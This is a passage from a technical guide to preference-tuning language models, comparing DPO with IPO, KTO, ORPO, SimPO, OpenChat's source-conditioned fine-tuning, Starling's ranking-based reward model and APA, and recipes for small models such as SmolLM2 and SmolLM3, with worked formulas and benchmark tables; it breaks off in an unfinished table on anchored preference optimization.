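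The extra DPO epochs helped after one epoch of SFT but did harm after more. Longer SFT may fit the model more closely to its teacher's exact wording, so that DPO has to distort it more, but nobody has tested this on Zephyr. The limit of one SFT epoch doesn't apply to every model, since SmolLM3 had four before its preference training. The safest approach is to save a checkpoint after each epoch and compare the checkpoints' answers.

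### What IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO change

Researchers have proposed dozens of alternatives to DPO. Four of the best known each change a different part of it.

| Method | Main change | Reference model | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | Yes | Pairs |
| IPO (identity preference optimization) | Aims for a fixed gap instead of an ever wider one | Yes | Pairs |
| KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) | Judges each answer separately | Yes | Single answers marked good or bad |
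| ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) | Combines SFT and preference training in one stage | No | Pairs |
| SimPO (simple preference optimization) | Uses the average log-probability per token | No | Pairs |

**IPO** responds to a weakness of DPO that *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes as overfitting when preferences are deterministic. If the data always marks the same answer as better, DPO can lower its loss forever by widening the margin. IPO replaces the loss with a squared error:

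L = ( log [π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − log [π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] − 1/(2β) )²

With β = 0.1, IPO's target gap is 5. The gap in the worked pair above is already 20, so IPO would shrink it, while DPO would keep widening it.

**KTO** suits data such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, where users rarely judge two answers to the same prompt. Its loss raises the probability of desirable answers and lowers that of undesirable ones. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) describes two coefficients that set each group's weight, which is useful when one group is much larger than the other.

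**ORPO** starts from the base model and needs no separate SFT stage. Its loss is

L = −log π_θ(y_w|x) − λ log σ( log odds(y_w) − log odds(y_l) )

where the odds of an answer are its probability p divided by 1 − p. The first term is ordinary SFT on the chosen answer, and λ sets the weight of the comparison. Because the SFT term directly rewards a higher probability for the chosen answer, it also works against likelihood displacement.

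**SimPO** divides each answer's log-probability by its length |y| and requires the chosen answer to win by a target margin γ:

L = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ )

SimPO compares answers by their log-probability per token. If a 100-token answer has a log-probability of −100 and a 300-token answer has −270, the short answer is far more probable as a whole, but SimPO scores the long one higher (−0.9 per token against −1.0). SimPO also drops the reference model, which saves memory but removes the restraint on drift from that model. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that it is never safe to train SimPO until its loss stops falling. Training for three epochs, as Zephyr did, would therefore be riskier with SimPO than with DPO.

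### Whether the alternatives work better

Papers introducing a new method usually report that it beats DPO, but the comparison may give the new method better settings. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned every method the same way, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. They used Llama models with three and eight billion parameters, trained on UltraChat and UltraFeedback, and repeated the test on Mistral 7B. After tuning, IPO, SimPO, ORPO and several others performed similarly to DPO or worse.

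Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested ORPO's main selling point, its single training stage. ORPO worked better with a separate SFT stage first and an added β, which make it much more like DPO. The most important difference between losses was whether they compare the two answers with each other or score each one on its own. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO all compare them, while anchored preference optimization, which Hugging Face chose for SmolLM3, scores them separately.

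Two studies from 2026 report scores for individual methods. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* rescored models that SimPO's developers had released, using GPT-4.1 as the judge. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 chat models on grade-school math, changing only the loss where possible.

| Training | MT-Bench, Llama 3 8B | MT-Bench, Mistral 7B | Math, Qwen 1.5B | Math, Qwen 7B |
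|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 4.82 | 4.53 | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 5.94 | 5.14 | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 6.01 | 4.73 | 52.2 | 81.4 |
| KTO | 6.03 | 4.56 | 51.2 | 80.2 |
| ORPO | 5.80 | 2.74 | – | – |
| SimPO | 6.09 | 5.34 | 38.7 | 85.8 |

No alternative beats DPO in every column. SimPO comes closest, with the best score in three columns, but it is more than ten points behind DPO on the smaller Qwen model. It also leads DPO on MT-Bench but trails it on AlpacaEval 2, where SimPO's length-corrected win rates were 6.8% on Llama and 4.3% on Mistral, against 9.4% and 5.1% for DPO. IPO and KTO match DPO on Llama but fall behind it on Mistral.

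Li also compared DPO with 19 alternatives on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, using five runs of each. None was significantly better, and only SimPO was significantly worse. ORPO averaged 53.9% against 49.8% for DPO, a difference that would have been significant if Li had not corrected for the number of comparisons. The result is therefore stronger evidence against large, reliable gains than against modest ones.

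SimPO's poor result may come from its settings. Li lists β = 0.1 and a SimPO target margin of 0.5. If SimPO used that β, the chosen answer's tokens would have to be, on average, about 148 times as probable as the rejected answer's to reach the target. The training method may also have contributed to the reversal at seven billion parameters, because Li trained that model with small added matrices instead of full fine-tuning. However, a check at three billion parameters found little difference between the two approaches.

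Li estimates that the choice of loss changes the score by about one point, while model size changes it by about 50. One point seems too low for the seven-billion-parameter model, where the four preference methods scored between 80.2% and 85.8%. But the differences almost vanished outside the training task. At 1.5 billion parameters, all the methods Li compared scored within 0.54 points of one another on competition math.

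DPO is the sensible choice for a first run because its settings are well known, while testing any alternative fairly requires a new search for good settings. KTO is worth considering when the data has no pairs, and SimPO when memory is limited. Lambert argues that the algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data. He regards DPO as a way to get a solid model rather than the best one, and notes that Olmo 3, an open model released in November 2025, still used it after SFT.

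## OpenChat and Starling: learning from source labels and from rankings

OpenChat's developers trained their model without preference pairs, labelling each conversation only with the name of the model that wrote it. Starling's developers used GPT-4's rankings of seven answers to each prompt, which is more information than DPO needs. They trained Starling from OpenChat 3.5, so its scores depend partly on OpenChat's method.

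### A marker for each source

Wang and colleagues used about 70,000 ShareGPT conversations, about 6,000 with answers from GPT-4 and the other 64,000 with answers from GPT-3.5. They treated the source as a rough measure of quality and gave every GPT-4 conversation a reward of 1 and every GPT-3.5 conversation a smaller reward, α. To check this assumption, they had GPT-4 score 128 random conversations from each source, and the GPT-4 conversations scored higher overall. This is weak evidence because GPT-4 was scoring some of its own answers, though few people would dispute the ordering.

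In ordinary SFT, the student trains on a mix of careful and careless answers to similar questions, all unlabeled, and learns a blend. Wang and colleagues instead gave each source its own chat template, which put a GPT-4 label before every turn in GPT-4 conversations and a GPT-3 label before every turn in the others. The student could then learn a separate way of answering for each label. When someone uses the finished model, the software always inserts the GPT-4 label.

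Putting the label at every turn worked much better than putting it only at the start of the conversation, perhaps because an early instruction has less effect as the conversation grows. Using the GPT-3 label in the trained model's prompts lowered its scores substantially, so the model had learned to tell the sources apart.

### Where the weights come from

Wang and colleagues call their method conditioned reinforcement learning fine-tuning, or C-RLFT. For each source c, the model should maximize this quantity:

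E[r_c(x, y)] − β KL(π, π_c)

This is the RLHF objective with a different reference. The penalty holds the student close to π_c, the distribution of answers that source c gives in the data, instead of to the base model. Wang and colleagues reasoned that even GPT-3.5's answers are usually better than a base model's. The solution has the same form as in the derivation of DPO:

π\*(y|x, c) = π_c(y|x, c) · exp(r_c/β) / Z(x, c)

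The conversations in the dataset are already samples from π_c. To move the student toward π\*, the training software can therefore reuse them and give each one a weight:

L = −E[ exp(r_c/β) · log π_θ(y|x, c) ]

This is the ordinary SFT loss multiplied by a constant for each source. With β = 1 and α = 0.1, the weights are 2.72 for GPT-4 and 1.11 for GPT-3.5, a ratio of 2.46. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues instead set the weights to 1 and 0.1, a ratio of 10. With α = 0.1, the formula gives that ratio only if β is about 0.39.

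The ratio changes the mixture a lot because GPT-4 wrote so few of the conversations. Without weights, its conversations make up about 9% of the total. If conversations from the two sources are equally long, a ratio of 2.46 raises that share to 19%, and a ratio of 10 raises it to 48%.

However, Wang and colleagues leave out Z(x, c) in the last step of the derivation, where it matters. Every answer from one source has the same reward, so Z(x, c) equals exp(r_c/β) and cancels the weight exactly. The optimal policy is then π_c itself, so the objective only trains the student to imitate each source under its own label. The weights can still affect the result, since both sources share one set of parameters and the student may fit the source with the larger weight more closely. But the weights are better understood as a practical setting than as a consequence of the reinforcement learning objective.

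### What the markers and the weights each added

The first model, openchat-13b, is a version of Llama 2 13B trained for five epochs. Its answers beat text-davinci-003's on 89.5% of AlpacaEval prompts. Against GPT-3.5, it won 57.5% of comparisons on MT-Bench and 85.0% on Vicuna-bench, an older set of questions from Vicuna's developers. Its average across the three benchmarks was 77.3%, the highest of the 13-billion-parameter models tested, ahead of Llama 2 13B Chat at 74.4%. Wang and colleagues concluded that openchat-13b outperforms GPT-3.5 on all three benchmarks, but this depends on the scoring method, because GPT-3.5 remained ahead when GPT-4 scored MT-Bench answers one at a time.

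They then removed the labels and the weights separately.

| Training | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | Vicuna-bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and weights | 89.5 | 57.5 | 85.0 | 77.3 |
| Labels only | 89.1 | 52.8 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| Weights only | 79.1 | 38.1 | 64.4 | 60.5 |
| Plain SFT on everything | 78.6 | 33.1 | 46.3 | 52.7 |
| Plain SFT on GPT-4 data | 85.8 | 33.4 | 84.4 | 64.5 |
| Plain SFT on GPT-3.5 data | 76.5 | 16.9 | 35.0 | 42.8 |

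The row for GPT-4 data contains an error, because its three scores average 67.9. A Vicuna-bench score of 74.4 would fit the printed average.

Most of the gain came from the source labels, which raised the average by 21.3 points over plain SFT. Adding the weights raised it by another 3.3 points, but this gain is uncertain because an MT-Bench win rate over 160 replies has a standard error of up to four points, and the AlpacaEval difference is only 0.4. The small gain from the weights fits the algebra above, in which the weights cancel once the student is conditioned on the source.

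Without labels, the weights change the mix of data that the student imitates. In the four runs without labels, the average score rose with GPT-4's share of the training data, from 42.8 at 0% to 52.7 at 9%, 60.5 at 48% and 64.5 at 100%. Discarding the other 64,000 conversations therefore worked better than giving them less weight. With labels, those conversations helped, most of all on MT-Bench, where the score rose from 33.4 with GPT-4 data alone to 57.5.

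Wang and colleagues also tested for lost ability with AGIEval, a collection of multiple-choice questions from exams such as the SAT and the law school admission test. The base model scored 35.0 and openchat-13b scored 36.4, while Llama 2 13B Chat fell to 25.8 and Vicuna to 20.7. They suggested that the Llama chat model had forgotten things, but a formatting problem seems more likely to explain at least part of its drop. Llama 2 13B Chat scored 25.7 on SAT English, close to random guessing, while its base model scored 65.5, and fine-tuning rarely erases that much reading ability. The results are therefore stronger evidence that openchat-13b kept its base model's abilities than that the other models lost theirs.

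### OpenChat 3.5 on Mistral 7B

OpenChat 3.5 applied the method to Mistral 7B. Its turn labels include GPT-4's name and the word "Correct", and a separate label switches the model to a coding mode. The developers had therefore extended the use of labels to mark type of task as well as quality.

Zhu and colleagues list OpenChat 3.5 at 7.81 on MT-Bench, 88.5 on AlpacaEval and 64.3 on MMLU. They list Zephyr, which uses the same base model, at 7.34, 90.6 and 61.4. OpenChat, trained without preference pairs, thus beat Zephyr on one chat benchmark and trailed it on the other. The two projects used different conversations, so the scores don't show which method is better, but they do show that a chat model could be competitive in late 2023 without a preference stage.

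### How GPT-4 ranked the answers in Nectar

Starling's preference dataset, Nectar, has about 183,000 English prompts from several public datasets, with seven answers each. The seven answers to each prompt form 21 pairs, which makes about 3.8 million pairs in all. The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback* names five of the models that wrote the answers: GPT-4, two versions of GPT-3.5, and the small chat models from Mistral AI and Meta.

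GPT-4 ranked the seven answers to each prompt, but it tended to favor the first two listed. A model whose answer was always listed first would gain an advantage unrelated to quality. Shuffling the answers spreads this advantage evenly, but individual rankings still contain errors. *Are You Sure?* (Devine, 2024) describes the remedy as randomized pairwise comparisons. When GPT-4 compares answers two at a time in random order, no answer comes first in every comparison.

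Devine used Nectar's procedure for a multilingual dataset and measured how stable such rankings are. GPT-4 ranked seven answers to each of 2,714 prompts five times, reordering the answers each time. All five rankings put the same answer first for only 8.4% of prompts and the same answer last for 20.2%. Devine's candidates included several strong models, so their answers were probably harder to separate than Nectar's, which included answers from both GPT-4 and seven-billion-parameter models. Even so, a single ranking clearly depends a good deal on chance.

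Repeating the ranking helps identify which prompts have reliable rankings. Devine used ORPO to train eight-billion-parameter models on the best and worst answers. The model trained on the half of the prompts with the most consistent rankings matched or beat the one trained on all of them in five of six languages on MT-Bench. But this method requires five rankings per prompt, and Nectar's developers paid for only one.

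### From a ranking to a reward

A reward model has to turn these rankings into a score for each answer. Zhu and colleagues used the *Plackett–Luce* model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the best of all K answers, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If r₁ is the reward of the answer in first place, r₂ that of the second and so on, the probability of the whole ranking is

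P = ∏ₖ [ exp(rₖ) / (exp(rₖ) + exp(rₖ₊₁) + … + exp(r_K)) ]

Suppose three answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The best answer comes first with probability 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72 + 1), or 0.665. The second then beats the third with probability 2.72/(2.72 + 1), or 0.731. The probability of the correct order is the product, 0.486, while the reverse order has a probability of 0.024. If all three rewards were equal, each of the six orders would have a probability of 0.167. Training adjusts the reward model to make GPT-4's actual rankings as probable as possible. With only two answers, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model used in ordinary reward models and DPO.

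OpenAI's researchers had instead split each InstructGPT ranking into pairs. In the example, the three pairs have probabilities of 0.731, 0.731 and 0.881, whose product is 0.471. Splitting treats the comparisons as independent, although the first two already imply the third. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that both methods find the correct reward with enough data, but that the full ranking formula eventually gives a more precise estimate. The proof assumes that the judge follows the Plackett–Luce model and that the reward is a simple linear function. GPT-4 may not follow that model, and a neural network's reward may not be linear, so the practical benefit could be small.

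To build the reward model, the developers replaced the last layer of a chat model, which normally predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number. In *Starling-RM-34B*, Zhu, Frick and colleagues compare the first Starling's reward model with a larger successor built on Yi-34B-Chat. The figures show how often each model scored the better answer higher.

| Test | 7B reward model | 34B reward model |
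|---|---|---|
| Human votes from Chatbot Arena | 76.2% | 80.7% |
| True over false answers in TruthfulQA | 68.4% | 71.2% |
| Safe over unsafe answers | 76.7% | 78.2% |

Each test used at most 1,000 prompts, so the standard error is about 1.4 points. The improvement on human votes is fairly clear, but the one on safety could be due to chance. The developers warn that both models probably share GPT-4's preferences, including those for longer answers and certain formats. Any such preference becomes part of the reward that the chat model is trained to maximize.

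### Training the chat model against the reward

Starling's first version, alpha, used *advantage-induced policy alignment* (APA). Zhu, Sharma and colleagues had introduced APA as an alternative to PPO in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023).

In each round, the chat model writes answers to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. A second network, the *value network*, estimates from each unfinished answer what the final score is likely to be. The *advantage* of a token is the amount by which choosing it improves that expected score. If s is the text so far and a is the next token, the loss is

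L = E[ ( log π_θ(a|s) − log π_init(a|s) − Adv(s, a)/λ )² ]

Here π_init is the chat model before this stage, and λ controls how far the new model may move from it, as β does in DPO. The loss gives every token a target probability. Suppose a token initially has a probability of 20% and an advantage of 0.05. With λ = 0.1, the value Zhu, Sharma and colleagues used, the target is 20% × e^0.5, or 33%. An advantage of −0.05 would give a target of 12%.

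The exact target would also be divided by a constant, Z(s), so that the probabilities add up to 1. APA assumes Z(s) is about 1, because advantages average roughly zero. If the other 80% of the probability in the example has an advantage of −0.0125, Z(s) is 1.04, so the error is small.

The squared error makes APA more restrained than PPO because it pulls a token's probability back down when the probability overshoots its target. PPO raises a token's probability in proportion to its advantage and uses a rule called clipping to stop once the probability has changed by more than a set ratio. *REBEL* (2024), a paper on another alternative to PPO, points out that clipping doesn't guarantee that the model stays close to its earlier version.

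In tests on LLaMA 7B with questions from programming forums and similar sites, APA got a higher reward than PPO for a similar amount of drift. In smaller models, PPO's reward eventually began to fall, while APA's did not. APA's developers ran these experiments using a public library's default settings for PPO, so a carefully tuned PPO might have done better.

They also tested advantage-weighted regression, an older method that multiplies each token's log-probability by exp(Adv/λ). At λ = 0.1, its loss exploded, which is understandable because an advantage of 1 gives a token a weight of about 22,000. OpenChat's loss has the same form, with one constant reward for each source in place of the advantage, but it avoids this problem because it has only two weights and a fixed dataset. APA, by contrast, performs poorly on a fixed dataset because it learns nothing about answers outside it, so Starling's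 developers had to generate new answers throughout training.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao also gave a theoretical reason for staying near the initial model. They proved that if the preference data rarely covers some kinds of answer, always choosing the answer with the highest learned reward can fail, no matter how much data there is.

### What changed between OpenChat 3.5 and Starling

Two groups measured the effect of this training. *REBEL* used OpenChat 3.5, Nectar and Starling's reward model to train a third model, so its comparison holds everything but the training algorithm nearly constant.

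| Test | Measured by | OpenChat 3.5 | Starling alpha | REBEL's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Starling's developers | 7.81 | 8.09 | – |
| MT-Bench | *REBEL* | 7.69 | 7.43 | 8.06 |
| AlpacaEval, first version | Starling's developers | 88.5 | 92.0 | – |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | *REBEL* | 12.2 | 14.7 | 17.3 |
| MMLU | Starling's developers | 64.3 | 63.9 | – |
| MMLU | *REBEL* | 63.6 | 63.4 | 63.7 |
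| Grade-school math | *REBEL* | 68.5 | 68.0 | 68.8 |

Both sets of measurements show a gain on AlpacaEval, even after a correction for length, but they differ on MT-Bench, where Starling's developers found an improvement of 0.28 and *REBEL* found a fall of 0.26. A different version of GPT-4 as judge or different generation settings might explain this, but one reported MT-Bench score is evidently not enough to establish the improvement. Human voters liked the model, which placed second in its size class on Chatbot Arena in February 2024, according to *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (2024).

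Knowledge and math hardly changed in either set. According to The Decoder, the developers said this kind of training mainly improves an answer's style.

*REBEL*'s algorithm is simpler than APA and did better on both chat benchmarks by the measures in the table. The current model writes two answers, y and y′, and a squared error trains the next version to satisfy

(1/η) ( log [π_new(y|x) / π_old(y|x)] − log [π_new(y′|x) / π_old(y′|x)] ) = r(x, y) − r(x, y′)

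where η sets the size of the step. The unknown constant Z cancels between the two answers, as it does in DPO, and the method needs no value network. On AlpacaEval 2 without the length correction, however, Starling was ahead, with 14.2% against 12.8%.

For the next release, *Starling-LM-7B-beta*, Zhu, Frick and colleagues started from a newer OpenChat model, used the 34-billion-parameter reward model, and went back from APA to PPO. The beta scored 8.12 on MT-Bench, only 0.03 above alpha and well within the variation between runs. It scored 65.1 on MMLU and 66.6 on grade-school math. The developers gave no reason for returning to PPO, and because they made all three changes at once, we can't tell from the result whether PPO or the larger reward model helped.

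The beta release did much worse in *How Many Parameters Does it Take to Change a Light Bulb?* (2024). The paper tested models, including several descendants of Mistral 7B, by having them play conversational games with themselves.

| Model | Game score |
|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5, first version | 23.64 |
| OpenChat 3.5, December 2023 | 18.22 |
| OpenChat 3.5, January 2024 | 17.10 |
| Mistral AI's own chat model | 8.01 |
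| Starling beta | 6.56 |

Starling beta began as the January version of OpenChat, so the drop of more than 60% in its score came from reinforcement learning. Games of this kind usually require short replies in a fixed format. A model that has learned to write longer, friendlier answers might break the rules even if it can still reason about the game. Scores also fell across successive OpenChat versions, although their developers reported better scores on other tests. A team that needs strict formats should check that the model still follows them after each stage of training.

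### How the two methods compare with DPO

| | OpenChat | DPO, as in Zephyr | Starling alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | The source of each conversation | The better answer in each pair | The order of seven answers |
| Amount of data | 70,000 conversations for openchat-13b | About 64,000 pairs | About 183,000 rankings |
| Models in use during training | The student | The student and a reference model | The student, its initial version, a value network and a reward model |
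| New answers during training | None | None | Throughout |

OpenChat's method needs the fewest resources and is the least likely to go wrong. It takes about as much compute as ordinary SFT, and it needs no extra labeling wherever the data records which model wrote each answer. Its main limit is that it treats all answers from the same source as equally good, so an incorrect GPT-4 answer counts ten times as much as an excellent GPT-3.5 answer. The student also only imitates examples, so it never learns which part of a poor answer to avoid.

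DPO takes more data work but can teach that contrast, and Geng and colleagues showed that it can do so even when both answers are mediocre. However, it trains on other models' answers, so the student gets no direct feedback on what it would write itself. Starling's training does give that feedback. Its reward model can reward the student for finding a better way to answer that no model in Nectar used, but it can also reward a flaw that none of those models had, which the student will then repeat.

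*REBEL* measured this trade-off on a simpler task, summarizing Reddit posts. Its win rates show how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to one written by a person.

| Model size | SFT | DPO | PPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 24.9 | 42.7 | 51.7 | 55.1 |
| 2.8 billion | 28.2 | 53.7 | 67.4 | 70.2 |
| 6.9 billion | 45.2 | 68.4 | 77.6 | 78.1 |

DPO needed less time and memory than PPO, but its win rate was about 9 to 14 points lower. At 2.8 billion parameters, both earned almost the same score from the reward model (2.40 for DPO and 2.37 for PPO), yet the DPO model had drifted more than twice as far from its starting point. Feedback on the student's own answers therefore seems valuable. Much of the benefit doesn't require PPO, since running DPO on freshly generated pairs raised the 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate to 63.1%. These results come from a narrow task in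 a paper promoting a competing method, and the 6.9-billion-parameter PPO score comes from another study.

For a small team in 2023, the choice of method depended mostly on what it already had. OpenChat's method needed only conversations with known sources, and DPO needed only a set of preference pairs. Starling's method made sense only for a team that could run four models at once and monitor training for problems.

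### What later recipes kept

Later developers still collected answers from several models, but most reduced the results to pairs. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes how Nvidia gathered answers from several models for its 340-billion-parameter model and recorded one chosen and one rejected answer for each prompt. A language model judged the early versions of this data, and a reward model judged the later ones. Starling's reward model only guided reinforcement learning, whereas Nvidia's also labeled training data.

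Training on full rankings remained uncommon. *Holistic Utility Preference Learning for Listwise Alignment* (2024) used rankings of up to eight answers, and *Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) used rankings of four. The second paper created its own dataset because public ranking data was scarce. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes Bradley–Terry as the most common basis for reward models and explains that pairs remain common because they are simple. Nectar seems to have become less popular as newer datasets appeared. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) included UltraFeedback but not Nectar among its four representative preference datasets.

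Lee et al. (*RLAIF vs. RLHF*, 2024) had a language model score the student's answers directly during reinforcement learning and got better results than with a separate reward model trained on AI labels. This removes a training stage, but the language model has to score every answer the student generates, which can be slow if the model is large.

OpenChat's source labels became less useful as strong teacher models became cheap. A team that can have one good model answer all its prompts has no weaker source to label. Using labels to separate two kinds of training answer resembles the way newer models switch between long reasoning and direct replies. In SmolLM3, for example, an instruction in the prompt selects the mode.

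## Adapting the recipe to models of three billion parameters and fewer

Zephyr, OpenChat 3.5 and Starling all have about seven billion parameters. Models with three billion or fewer can run on phones and ordinary laptops, and developers were trying Zephyr's recipe on them by around the end of 2023. The recipe's stages are the same at this size, but the base model has less ability for fine-tuning to bring out.

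Mistral AI derived all three sizes of its Ministral models from one larger model, so they give a good measure of the loss. *Ministral 3* reports the scores below. The first three rows are for the base models and the last is for the chat models.

| Test | 14 billion | 8 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | 74.9 | 68.1 | 59.2 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 29.9 | 25.8 | 21.9 |
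| MATH (competition math) | 67.6 | 62.6 | 60.1 |
| Arena Hard (difficult chat prompts, scored by a judge model) | 55.1 | 50.9 | 30.5 |

As model size decreases from 14 to 3 billion parameters, the trivia score falls by about a fifth, the math score by about a ninth, and the chat score by almost half. Most of the drop in the chat score occurs below eight billion parameters. Mistral AI found its smallest base model more sensitive to fine-tuning settings than the two larger ones.

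### TinyLlama, StableLM Zephyr and the first SmolLM

TinyLlama 1.1B Chat's recipe was the closest to Zephyr's. Its developers fine-tuned the base model on UltraChat and then ran DPO on UltraFeedback. Stability AI used the same two stages for StableLM Zephyr 3B, but added math and other instruction data to UltraChat and a second set of preference pairs to UltraFeedback.

Hugging Face's first SmolLM models, released in 2024 with 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, showed that data suited to a larger student can be wrong for a small one. *SmolLM 135M Instruct* describes two versions. For the first, the team fine-tuned on Python code and on WebInstruct, the science-heavy dataset that led a model to answer greetings with equations. It then ran one epoch of DPO on small public preference sets.

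For the second version, the team replaced WebInstruct with about 2,000 everyday conversations, filtered Magpie-Pro data and a small part of OpenHermes. The description of this version doesn't mention DPO. At 360 million parameters, the second version won 63.3% of its AlpacaEval comparisons with the first. If the team did drop DPO, the gain from better instruction data outweighed any loss from dropping it.

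The smallest models also lose more quality when compressed. Hugging Face noticed that storing the weights in four bits made the 135- and 360-million-parameter models worse, so it distributes them at higher precision. At 16 bits per parameter, the smaller one takes only about 270 megabytes.

### SmolLM2's preference stage changed little

The SmolLM2 team trained its 1.7-billion-parameter model with two epochs of SFT on SmolTalk, then two epochs of DPO. The team tried four public preference datasets for DPO, and UltraFeedback gave the most consistent improvements. *SmolLM2* reports scores for both stages.

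| Test | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 6.11 | 6.13 |
| IFEval | 57.1 | 56.7 |
| Grade-school math | 47.5 | 48.8 |
| MATH | 19.6 | 21.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.1 | 19.3 |

Zephyr gained 0.70 points on MT-Bench from DPO, and SmolLM2 gained 0.02. This fits the earlier results, in which weak base models gained little. But SmolLM2's DPO was also much gentler than Zephyr's. It used β = 0.5 instead of 0.1, which holds the student closer to the reference model, and batches of 128 pairs instead of 32. If the SmolLM2 team used all of UltraFeedback, its DPO training took about 1,000 updates, compared with Zephyr's 5,800.

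The learning rate was 0.000001, 300 times smaller than in SFT. Hugging Face later advised trying rates 5 to 20 times smaller than in SFT, which would have meant at least 0.000015 here. The small gain could therefore come from the settings as much as from the model's size, and the paper has no comparison that separates the two.

SmolLM2 was already competitive after SFT. Its final IFEval score of 56.7 was higher than those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B (47.4) and Llama 3.2 1B (53.5), but Qwen led on MT-Bench with 6.52.

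For the 360- and 135-million-parameter versions of SmolLM2, the team removed function calling and the hardest Magpie-Ultra conversations from SmolTalk, then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, as it had for the larger model. It also repeated its pretraining data experiments at these sizes and found that training on good data throughout worked better than the multi-stage approach it used for the larger model. *SmolLM2* doesn't report scores before and after DPO for these two models.

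Learning rates for SFT vary widely among small models. *SmolTulu*, a 2024 paper on applying the Tülu 3 recipe to SmolLM2, argues that a higher ratio of learning rate to batch size can improve small models' reasoning. With batch size measured in tokens, that ratio was 15 times Zephyr's for SmolLM2 and 200 times Zephyr's for the second version of the original SmolLM. But SmolLM3's final SFT rate was the same as Zephyr's, 0.00002, so not all models under seven billion parameters use a high rate.

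### SFT and DPO on a 124-million-parameter model

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) directly compared SFT and DPO on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The main task was to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. DPO used the correct label as the chosen answer and the wrong label as the rejected one.

| Training | Accuracy |
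|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87 |
| DPO only | 89.46 |
| Three epochs of SFT, then DPO | 89.77 |
| Nine epochs of SFT, then DPO | 90.05 |

Feng and Yang ran each setting once and didn't treat the differences as statistically significant. The choice between full fine-tuning and LoRA, which is QLoRA without the compression, mattered more. After SFT and DPO, full fine-tuning scored 90.05 and LoRA 88.48, and LoRA didn't shorten training on their hardware. More varied data also helped. Two passes over 283,000 examples gave 86.8% accuracy, while ten passes over a tenth of them gave 83.3% in about the same training time.

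This is weak evidence about chat models. With only two possible answers, a preference pair contains the same information as the correct label, so DPO had no extra information to train on. In chat, a preference pair can show which of two acceptable answers is better, which SFT on one answer can't do. The study's result on LoRA is more likely to apply to chat models, since QLoRA also lowered the small Tülu 2 model's chat score.

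### SmolLM3 learned to reason before SFT

The three-billion-parameter SmolLM3 can either reason at length before answering or reply directly. Its base model took 24 days to train on 384 Nvidia H100 GPUs, so the fine-tuning stages used little compute by comparison.

Hugging Face then added a *mid-training* stage between pretraining and SFT. The team trained the model for four passes over 35 billion tokens of reasoning text, including long solutions written by the large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. This came to about 140 billion tokens, roughly 20 times as many as in the SFT stage. The team wanted to teach general reasoning first so that SFT could focus on particular tasks.

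Hugging Face's training playbook reports that this raised scores when the SFT data stayed the same. With reasoning switched on, scores nearly tripled on AIME 2025, a high-school math competition, and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and rose by ten points on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Scores for direct answers also rose by about four to six points on reasoning tests.

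The playbook cites a similar result for Microsoft's Phi-4-Mini, which is slightly larger than SmolLM3. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 10.0% to 30.0% after mid-training on R1's solutions and to 43.3% after fine-tuning on more of them. DPO then raised it to 50.0%, and reinforcement learning to 57.5%. About 70% of the total gain came from the two stages that used R1's solutions. The playbook advises against mid-training when the only aim is a conversational style, or when the base model can already reason.

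The team then ran SFT on the 1.8 billion tokens of SmolTalk2. In early trials, the model failed badly at switching reasoning on after the first turn of a conversation. The team had seen in an earlier project that single-turn reasoning examples don't teach a model to reason in later turns. It therefore took single-turn instructions from Tülu 3, used Qwen3-32B to extend them into longer conversations with reasoning, and added these to the mixture, which largely fixed the problem.

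### Anchored preference optimization

For SmolLM3's preference stage, Hugging Face combined Tülu 3's preference pairs for direct answers with new pairs for reasoning. Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answers in the new pairs and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. The team didn't have a judge compare the answers because it assumed that the much larger model's were reliably better.

The team trained on these pairs with *anchored preference optimization* (APO), from D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. APO responds to the weakness of DPO described earlier, that the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. Let r_w and r_l be the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, defined as in DPO. The variant used for SmolLM3, APO-zero, has the loss

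L = −σ(r_w) + σ(r_l)

The rewards appear in separate terms. One term falls when the chosen answer becomes more likely, and the other falls when the rejected answer becomes less likely. A second variant, APO-down, has the loss

L = σ(r_w) − σ(r_w − r_l)

This lowers the probability of both answers, but lowers that of the rejected answer more. It suits data in which even the chosen answers are worse than what the student would write. The table shows all three losses for the pair used in the DPO example, with β = 0.1.

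| Change in log-probability (chosen, rejected) | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
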